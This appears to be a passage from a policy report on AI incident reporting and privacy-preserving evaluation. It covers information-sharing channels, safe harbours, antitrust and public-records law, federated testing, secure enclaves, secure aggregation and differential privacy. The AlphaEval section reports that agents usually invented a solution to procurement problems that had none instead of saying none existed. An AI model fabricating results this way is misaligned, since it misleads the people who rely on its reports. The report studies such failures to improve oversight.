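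NIST has since published a report on the May workshop (IR 8621), which more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. NIST therefore regards the role of a deployer such as a hospital as an open question.

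### How companies share warnings with each other

The leading AI developers have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share safety and security information. The Forum's presentation to NIST's workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describes three kinds of material: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The public sees only what the Forum or its members choose to publish. Hospitals and banks do not take part as deployers, and an error such as an AI system omitting a patient's allergy fits none of the three categories.

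The Forum says it has no role in mandatory reporting, and warns governments against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The concern is fair, since a company might hesitate to warn a rival if doing so started a legal deadline. But keeping sharing separate from mandatory reporting also means that several developers could know about a danger before any authority does.

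Deployers fit better into information sharing and analysis centers, which pass warnings about cyberattacks between companies in the same industry. Banks and health organisations each have one. Most of the warnings go to members, though the centers publish some alerts. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new center to share AI security threats across critical industries, and these threats could include attacks on deployers' systems. The government's progress on the center is unclear.

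MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on AI systems. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives voice cloning and tampering with models as examples. MITRE shares information with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues did not find that it makes reports public.

Nearly all of this sharing concerns attacks. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) suggests that this is because companies find it commercially simpler to cooperate on security, while records of accidents and malfunctions can also be used as evidence in product-liability suits. A hospital may be sued over a malfunction it reports, whereas in an attack it is the victim.

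McGregor also points out that governments use a lot of AI and so have their own reasons to collect reports of failures. Turri proposes linking public inventories of AI systems, such as those of federal agencies, to incident reports, which would let investigators track a system's updates and failures. An agency could begin with its own systems, without first persuading private companies to join.

### Public databases and flaw reports

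McGregor runs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, which anyone can read or contribute to. Human editors review each submission, and the database held 6,173 reports by May 2026. The OECD runs a mostly automated tracker that searches the news and was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025. Both help people follow failures that have become public. But if only the hospital knows of an omission, journalists can't write about it, so the OECD tracker won't find it.

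Deployers could submit their own findings to the AI Incident Database, but most of its leading contributors have come from civil society. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds that such databases often lack the information others would need to prevent a recurrence. McGregor wants to combine counts of harm with estimates of how widely people use a technology, much as road-safety researchers calculate crashes per mile. That would help with public incidents but could not reveal unreported ones.

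Flaw-reporting schemes accept reports of problems before they have hurt anyone. But AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they had found flaws affecting several developers and did not know whom to tell. They often had to fill in several forms. Eight of the 12 reporting channels surveyed coordinate with other organisations, but the survey found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

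The tool that Longpre and colleagues built, also called FLARE-AI, lets anyone write one report and send it to many recipients. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and accepts hazards as well as incidents. Users can download the report without leaving a copy on the site, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. This avoids a central store of unrepaired weaknesses that attackers could steal. It also means that the tool does not compare reports, so any patterns are left for the recipients to spot. What the public sees also depends on the recipients' policies, and nine of the 12 surveyed channels allow public disclosure.

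The hospital could use FLARE-AI today. Its designers consulted 49 experts, mostly from AI companies, universities, incident databases and security bodies, and none from a hospital, bank or law firm. The designers have tried prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool increases reporting. They have also left for later work the faults that pass down a supply chain, which could affect the hospital if its record supplier built the summary tool on another company's model.

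Most complaints will probably go to that supplier. A European Commission poll found that 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Hospitals may behave differently from consumers, but the poll suggests that a reporting scheme should collect complaints from suppliers as well as from customers who find the scheme themselves.

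A scheme aimed at deployers could start with financial companies. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) proposes a global database of significant AI incidents in finance, modelled partly on aviation. It suggests that regulators could require reports of near misses, such as an AI system's output approaching a prohibited trading limit. The scheme is still only a proposal, but it might be easier to build on the reporting banks already do for their regulators than to create a new system.

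### What hospitals already have

American hospitals have a channel close to the one described at the start of this section. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, they can send safety reports to patient safety organisations, which the government lists as qualified to collect and analyse them. The law generally keeps reports prepared for these organisations out of court. It does not protect patient records or other documents that exist separately, so a hospital's original test log would probably remain open to discovery.

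Hospitals could use this route to report allergies that an AI product omitted, without waiting for a new AI law. The standard forms have categories for medication errors and for faults in health software, and either might fit. Analysts could recognise a pattern only if hospitals chose the same category and recorded the AI product's name and version. Outsiders see de-identified totals and lessons, not individual reports.

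Insurers are another possible source, because organisations that want a claim paid have to say what went wrong. CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals, runs a database that pools malpractice claims from many organisations and sorts them with a shared set of codes. Participants can compare themselves with others, while the public sees selected studies. An insurer also knows how many hospitals it covers, which gives it a rough denominator for estimating how often problems occur, though it may not know how many AI summaries those hospitals produced.

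Insurers receive claims late, however, and only after somebody has suffered a loss. The allergy dropped in the test would never produce a claim. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies, as some have begun to do, will learn even less. Insurers could ask for test results before selling cover, but the cybersecurity lawyers who refused to give them written reports would probably object to sharing those too. Hoefer suggests that information could also flow to insurers, who could learn from good incident records which precautions reduce losses.

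| Channel | Who can take part | What it collects | What outsiders see | Do deployers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Mainly organisations training or testing advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | Whatever an organisation or agency chooses to publish | Invited, but not the main audience |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Selected publications | Not as deployers |
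| Industry information-sharing centers | Members in one industry | Mainly cyber threats | Some alerts | Yes |
| MITRE's AI site | Companies | Mainly attacks on AI | Little or nothing | Open to them |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Incidents, mostly public ones | The database | Seldom the main contributors |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Flaws, hazards and incidents | Depends on the recipient | Open to them |
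| Patient safety organisations | Health-care providers | Safety events and near misses | De-identified totals and lessons | Yes |
| Insurers | Policyholders | Claims | Selected studies | Yes, usually after a loss |

### What a safe harbour can promise

A safe harbour is a legal promise that, within stated limits, nobody will use a good-faith report against the reporter. Its value depends on who can make the promise. The FAA can waive a pilot's penalty because it imposes those penalties. A hospital worries more about a patient's lawsuit, which NIST has no power to stop. Keeping the report out of court requires legislation like the patient-safety law. If a hospital's contract forbids publishing test results, the hospital would also need the supplier's consent or a law that overrides the contract.

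Independent researchers may test a product without permission and fear that the provider will sue them or close their accounts. They need a different promise, that the provider will do neither. Longpre and colleagues call such safe harbours essential for these researchers. A safe harbour would do little for a hospital that is already entitled to test the product it bought.

Some evidence suggests that legal protection would encourage reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were protected from discovery. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, and the railroads' experience suggests caution.

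Legal protection alone may also not be enough to make reporting worthwhile. In the earlier example, reporting cost the hospital $20,000 and brought it $2,000 in benefits. Suppose $12,000 of that cost was legal fees and risk, and a safe harbour eliminated it. The hospital would still lose $6,000 by reporting. A scheme would also have to shorten the paperwork or offer something in return, such as a private comparison with similar hospitals.

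The main objection to safe harbours is that they could protect negligence. For example, a hospital might learn in March that its tool omits patients' allergies, report the fault, and keep using the tool without fixing it. If a patient died in September and the safe harbour covered everything the hospital knew about the fault, the family might be unable to prove that the hospital had known about it.

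A narrower law would protect only the report, so the family could still demand the original test log and question the staff. The patient-safety law works roughly this way. The hospital would gain less from reporting, because the most damaging evidence might be in the log. People who want more reports and people who want injured patients to be able to make their case in court disagree on this point, and no wording will fully satisfy both.

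Placing conditions on the protection can reduce the conflict. Aviation's protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. An AI law could also withdraw protection from anyone who did not fix a dangerous fault, or stop using the product, within a fixed time. The hospital in the March example would lose its protection, but a hospital that corrected its prompt the same afternoon and checked the result would keep it.

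Lawmakers can also set up separate systems for learning and punishment. Few schemes try to do both, because the prospect of a fine discourages the candid reports that help others learn. But compulsory reporting has benefits that a confidential scheme might not reproduce. A 2023 study by Kesari found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful.

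European aviation law has both a duty to report and a voluntary scheme. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, it combines them with compulsory de-identification and a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes they report. The paper suggests a similar approach for the provider's duty to report under the EU AI Act. For deployers, that could mean compulsory reports of serious harm, confidential reports of near misses and no protection for recklessness.

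### Antitrust and public records

When competitors exchange information, antitrust authorities may suspect them of coordinating. A hospital's warning to others that a product omits patients' allergies is unlikely to raise concern, but an agreement among hospitals to stop buying the product could look like a boycott. Developers face a greater risk because there are so few of them. If they agreed to delay their next models until everyone had fixed a shared weakness, a regulator might see that as an agreement to restrict supply.

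A trusted third party can lower the antitrust risk by collecting reports separately and sending everyone the same warning. Each hospital then makes its own decision, and the hospitals never discuss prices or purchasing plans. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Similar guidance on sharing information about AI failures would reassure cautious lawyers.

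Public-records laws are a separate problem because anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to request a report that a hospital sends to a federal agency. The Act exempts confidential commercial information, and a 2019 Supreme Court decision made that exemption easier to use, but a hospital can't be certain how an agency or court will apply it. The Act generally doesn't cover a private third party, though state law may still require a public hospital to release the copy in its own files.

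Blanket secrecy could also stop a journalist from showing that a regulator had ignored repeated warnings. One compromise would be to exempt the original reports from disclosure for a limited time, but require the scheme to publish each product's name, the number of reports about it and the supplier's response. Readers could then see, for example, that twelve hospitals had complained about a product and had gone a year without a repair, even if they could not identify the hospitals.

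Congress has dealt with these legal risks together before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests when they shared certain information about cyber threats. It did not cover ordinary malfunctions such as a missing allergy. It also had an expiry date and lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it. A hospital's lawyer would want to know whether such protection would still apply when a patient sued.

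## Technical ways to combine results without exposing them

A hospital might trust the body that collects reports but still not want to give it patients' records, test cases or even a count of its failures. Several technical methods reduce how much it has to reveal, but they only help if hospitals record their results in a form that others can combine.

### What a usable record contains

If the hypothetical hospital reported only that its summary tool had "passed 299 of 300 tests", nobody could safely add that to another hospital's figures. As a full record, with some details invented here, the finding might look like this:

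| Field | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Product and model | Summary tool, version 4.2; underlying model not known |
| Configuration | Hospital's prompt, version 3; record software, version 11; model settings not known |
| Task | Drafting discharge summaries for adult patients |
| Choice of cases | Past stays, with extra patients on long medication lists |
| Failure definition | A drug allergy in the patient's record does not appear in the draft |
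| Runs | 300 drafts, one per patient; 90 patients had a recorded drug allergy |
| Failures | 1 |
| Severity | Could kill or seriously injure; no actual harm |
| Cause | Model or hospital software, not established |

The number of patients with an allergy matters because the tool can only omit an allergy if the patient has one. One failure in 300 drafts is therefore one in 90 among patients with an allergy, and a hospital where allergies are more common should expect more failures from the same tool. The record contains no patient data or test cases, though the software version might help someone guess which hospital wrote it.

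A common format for AI test results already exists. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard record and a public database built on it. Each record lists who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used, and how to read the score, including whether higher is better. Individual prompts and outputs go in an optional separate file, so a hospital could keep that file private and send only the main record to a confidential scheme instead of the public database.

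By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 formats. Contributors may leave fields blank, since a stricter rule would have excluded many published results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that model providers disclosed settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, less than 25% of the time, and named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time.

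Such gaps can make two scores impossible to compare. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model that scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the same multiple-choice benchmark. The testers used different software to run and grade the benchmark. The database keeps such conflicting results side by side, with the details that might explain the difference.

The large AI companies have had the same problem with SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI stopped using in February. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the problems and gave the model a planning tool and other tools. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's reasoning mode. It averaged Claude Opus 4.5's score over five attempts. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 attempts. Starting with o3-mini, OpenAI used only 477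 of the problems, and Google averaged 10 attempts for Gemini 3.

The 23 missing problems alone could change a ranking. A model that solved 80% of OpenAI's 477 problems would score 76% on the full set if it failed the other 23, and 81% if it solved them all. That five-point difference is almost as large as the six-point rise in the benchmark's best score in the half-year before OpenAI dropped it.

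Governments have begun to say what evaluators should report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks for the test's purpose and method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better.

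ISED also accepts that evaluators should withhold some information, such as test questions that could leak into training data and methods for bypassing safeguards. It suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer that has to fix any faults.

An international network of government AI institutes published guidance on automated testing in July 2026. The guidance covers how to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring, but not how to build a new test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how to test whole systems, rather than models, among the questions the network has not settled. A hospital that builds its own test of a complete product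 needs help with both building the test and testing a whole system.

### Publishing the design and keeping the cases

A hospital can let outsiders judge its test without showing them the questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend publishing a benchmark's design and keeping its content private. The design is an account of what the test is meant to measure, with evidence that it does so. The content includes the questions, the answers and the scoring rule.

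The hospital would first write down what it counts as a dangerous omission, how it picked the 300 stays and who wrote the model answers. Two doctors would then grade the same drafts separately. The hospital would publish these details with the results and how often the doctors agreed, but keep the patients' records and model answers private. Other hospitals could criticise the method or build a matching test from their own patients. This would mostly take staff time, including time to replace cases that leak.

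The owner of the SAT, the American college admissions test, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST similarly tests companies' face recognition software on images the companies have never seen and publishes detailed reports, including on errors that affect some demographic groups more than others.

Truong and colleagues argue that a completely secret test loses credibility because outsiders can't check whether it measures what its owner claims. The owner may also have a conflict of interest. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and also supplies training data, so its clients might have trained their models on material that resembles the test. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, publishes nearly all its prompts and outputs, so anyone can check the results, but developers can also train models on the questions.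 Even HELM withholds some medical items to protect patients.

People who favor full openness reply that secret tests give an advantage to anyone with inside access, and that testers can deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. That could work for programming problems, but a hospital can't publish new patient records every few months.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping the scoring rule private to stop developers from tailoring models to it. To combine results, hospitals would have to change this part of the proposal and share the rule with one another, because they can add up the model failures they find only if they all apply the same rule.

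The provider can still see cases that the hospital keeps from the public. Truong and colleagues point out that a company hosting a model receives every question in full each time someone runs the test, whereas people who sit an exam remember little of it. The hospital can rely on a contract that forbids training on its data, or look for a technical barrier.

### Sending the test to each hospital

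In federated evaluation, a coordinator sends a test to each participant instead of collecting their data. The coordinator writes a program that runs the summary tool on a set of records and checks the drafts. Each hospital installs the program, runs it on its own patients' records and returns only the number of drafts and the number of failures. The coordinator then adds up the counts.

The dropped allergy suits this method fairly well, because most record systems hold allergies in a list that a program can compare with the draft. The program would still make mistakes. If the record says "penicillin" and the draft names a particular penicillin drug, a crude check would wrongly report an omission. Before returning the count, someone at each hospital would need to read the flagged drafts and check a sample of the others for omissions the program missed.

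Patients' records stay hidden from the coordinator and from other hospitals, but the coordinator learns each hospital's count, and the hospitals can see the test. The main difficulty is that 200 hospitals with different software would have to put their records into a form that the same program can read. The program includes the definition of failure, so every hospital uses the same one.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives MedPerf as a working example. MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, runs the platform to test medical AI on private data that never leaves the institution holding it. MedPerf has also tested encrypted models for medical images, which protects the developer as well as the patients. However, a tool that writes discharge summaries usually runs on its supplier's computers, so a hospital that keeps its records away from the coordinator may still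 send them to the supplier.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

Trask and colleagues' method hides the test from the provider and the model from the tester. Normally, either the tester sends questions to the provider's servers, where the provider could read them, or the provider hands over the model's weights and risks losing its most valuable property.

The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using keys that even the company running the computer can't read. The manufacturer also builds a secret into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Both sides can check this signature to confirm that the enclave is running only the program they agreed on.

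In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the necessary software, and two evaluators. One was AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, and the other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The procedure had these steps:

1. Google prepared the weights of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model and the code to run it, and each evaluator prepared its private prompts. AVERI's came from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons that no model had ever processed.
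2. One party started an enclave on Google's cloud. This gave it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special access.
3. Both parties checked the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software.
4. Each party uploaded its material in encrypted form and reviewed the other's code. A party could black out secret parts of its code if an automatic check showed that they used only approved functions, none of which could send data out.
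5. When both had approved, the enclave ran the test and released the results to whichever party they had agreed on.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. An earlier trial, run in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

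Trask and colleagues cite a figure from the chipmaker NVIDIA that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. They found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort. A large AI company can manage this work, but 200 hospitals could hardly negotiate such agreements one by one.

The pilot also fell short of the full design. Gemini relied on some proprietary code that the partners could neither inspect nor restrict to approved functions, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild part of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud company and the chipmaker not colluding against the user, and here the cloud company also owned the model. So AVERI still had to trust Google somewhat, though less than if it had sent Google the questions.

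The public learned little about Gemini itself. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI graded its run alone and gave Google a confidential report, and that nobody published a safety score. An enclave protects the inputs to a test, but the parties still decide what happens to the results.

The pilot tested a model, but a failure at a hospital may have come from the hospital's own prompt or record software. To reproduce the failure, the hospital would have to put that software into the enclave too.

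### Turning company tasks into a benchmark

Companies can also release a version of their work as test material. Lu and colleagues built AlphaEval this way, from 94 tasks supplied by seven companies. They spent about a month meeting with and visiting each company to learn how it did the work and to choose a part that could stand alone. The company's experts supplied or checked the reference answers. The company then packaged each task with its instructions, input files and scoring program, and revised the tasks with the researchers three or four times.

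The partners agreed to share anonymised data, but they were wary of revealing their scoring criteria, which contain knowledge that competitors could use. Lu and colleagues have released their evaluation software and method so that other organisations can build similar tests. To avoid contamination, the companies would have to replace tasks as they became public.

Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products. Scores depended heavily on the type of work. In procurement, which mostly involved choosing the lowest-cost parts that met a set of requirements, the best combinations scored 88 out of 100. In recruitment, none scored above 39. One recruitment task was to pick six of 24 applicants, and the researchers compared the agent's picks with the company's real interview decisions. If the company had also picked six, random choice would score 25 on average.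 A low score on this task could mean that the agent chose badly or that it disagreed with debatable choices by the company.

The benchmark revealed dangerous behavior. When a procurement problem had no solution, the agents usually made one up instead of saying that none existed. In clinical trial scheduling, an agent that misidentified the first day of treatment got the dates of all the later visits wrong. Companies that use agents for such work could add checks for both errors to their own tests.

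Claude Opus 4.6 graded many of the answers and was also the model in the top-scoring combination, so the grading could have been biased in its favor. Two experts checked a sample of 1,000 grading decisions and agreed with 85% and 90% of them. Opus 4.6 also did best in procurement, where a program checked the answers, so its lead does not rest only on its own grading.

AlphaEval makes the seven companies' private tasks available, but not the results of their private tests. Readers learn how commercial agents handle the companies' work without learning which failures the companies had already found in their own products. AlphaEval's 94 tasks are also far too few to find rare failures. A model that made no dangerous mistakes on them could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

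### Adding up counts that nobody can see

Federated evaluation still shows the coordinator how many failures each hospital had. Secure aggregation hides even that. Suppose hospital A saw one dropped allergy and hospitals B and C saw none. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts:

| Hospital | True count | Random numbers | What it sends |
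|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +470 +212 | 683 |
| B | 0 | −470 +905 | 435 |
| C | 0 | −212 −905 | −1,117 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The random numbers cancel, so the coordinator gets the correct total without learning who saw the failure. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so the size of the number sent reveals nothing. With 200 hospitals there would be 19,900 pairs. If one hospital dropped out halfway, its numbers would no longer cancel, so practical systems need a way to recover. An enclave could do the same job. The hospitals would all check its program, send their counts and receive only the total.

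A total of 12 failures doesn't show whether 12 hospitals saw one each or two hospitals saw six each. The hospitals can count how many of them saw failures with a second secure sum, in which each submits 1 if it saw any and 0 if it saw none. But the coordinator still wouldn't know which hospitals those were, so it couldn't ask them what software they used.

It also couldn't detect an obvious mistake. If a hospital typed 30 instead of 3, the total would be 27 too high. The program would have to reject impossible entries before encrypting them, and it couldn't detect one that was possible but wrong.

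### Why small counts are hard to publish

A published total can still expose a hospital. If 199 hospitals report 11 failures in total, and the total rises to 12 when the 200th joins, anyone who sees both totals can tell that the 200th hospital had a failure. Differential privacy guards against this. *Hashmarks* (2023) summarises the technique as adding noise to combined data to protect individuals while preserving useful information.

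Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of reports that differ only in what one hospital submitted, and let *M* be the procedure that adds noise and publishes a total. *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

The number *ε* sets the strength of the protection. At *ε* = 1, changing one hospital's report multiplies the probability of any published result by at most about 2.7. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

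The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of *Δ*/*ε*. Here *Δ* is the most that one hospital can change the total. The noise stays within about 3*Δ*/*ε* of zero 95% of the time. For *ε* = 1, that gives these ranges:

| True total | Published total if each hospital can add at most 1 | Published total if each hospital can add up to 6 |
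|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 4 | −17 to 19 |
| 12 | 9 to 15 | −6 to 30 |
| 120 | 117 to 123 | 102 to 138 |

The noise is the same size whether a failure is common or rare. An error of three hardly matters in a total of 120, and even a total of 12 could still be useful, because chance already makes that count uncertain by more than three. But this holds only if each hospital reports whether it saw the failure, not how often. Counting all six failures from one hospital while still protecting that hospital's privacy requires more noise, enough to overwhelm a total of 12.

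Each figure becomes less accurate when the pool publishes more than one. By the simplest accounting, the values of *ε* for successive releases add up. To publish monthly and keep the year's total at 1, the pool would have to use an *ε* of one-twelfth for each release, and the noise would grow to about 36 in either direction. Dividing the hospitals by software version doesn't add to the total, because each hospital appears in only one group. However, if four groups had about three failures each, every group's count could be off by up to three.

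The noise affects early warnings most. Suppose the pool raises an alarm whenever the noisy total is above 3, which limits false alarms to about 2.5% when no hospital has seen the failure. An alarm is almost certain if 12 hospitals have seen it, but the chance is only about 7% if one has. The pool would therefore usually miss a new danger when a warning could do the most good.

Noise can't help with the most useful message either, because nobody can add it to a sentence such as "this tool sometimes leaves out drug allergies". For failures this rare, hospitals would probably do better to let a trusted analyst check one report and write a warning. They could then use secure aggregation to count cases and publish the count only when enough hospitals had taken part. This offers no mathematical guarantee, but patients' records would never leave the hospitals, and a hospital's wish to avoid embarrassment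 deserves less protection than a patient's privacy.

### Missing results and differing definitions

Each of these methods can run correctly on incomplete data. If a hospital deletes its one bad case before running the shared program, it will report an accurate count of the remaining 299. An enclave can prove which program ran, but not whether a participant had already tried ten versions elsewhere and brought in the best. Secure aggregation makes this kind of selection harder to catch, because nobody can see that one hospital's results look too good.

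Rules set in advance would give hospitals much less chance to pick easy cases. The coordinator could name a month only after hospitals had signed up, and the program could run on every patient discharged in that month. An auditor could then compare the number of runs with the number of discharges. A hospital that expected a bad result could still decline to join.

Someone also has to decide which failures count as the same. Suppose one draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, another lists no known allergies, and a third refers the reader to the full record. A program searching for the word "penicillin" would count all three as omissions. A doctor would probably consider the false statement the most dangerous and might not call the third a failure.

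People have to read examples to settle such cases, but the privacy methods hide them. Hospitals could write fictional examples, as ISED suggests for sensitive tests, and agree on how to classify them before anyone starts counting. They would have to revisit the agreement from time to time. Several of AlphaEval's partner companies raised their standards during the project as the agents improved. If hospitals did the same, reported failures could rise just because doctors had become harder to satisfy.
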